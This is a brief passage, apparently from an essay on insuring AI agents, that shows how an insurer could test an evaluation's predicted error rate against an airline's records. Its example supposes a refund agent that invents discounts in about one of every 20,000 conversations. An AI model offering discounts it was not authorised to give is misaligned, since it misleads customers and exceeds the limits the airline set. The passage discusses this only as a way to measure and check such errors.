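An insurer could test the first link without waiting for claims. Suppose a performance evaluation suggests that the refund agent invents a discount in one of every 20,000 conversations. At 2,000,000 conversations a year, the insurer should expect about eight invented discounts a month. It could record this prediction when the policy begins and compare it with the airline's records a month later. If such predictions were roughly right for a few dozen policyholders, insurers would have good evidence that the evaluation measures common errors. They would have to pool results from hundreds of agents, and probably wait several years, to check predictions about rare frauds.
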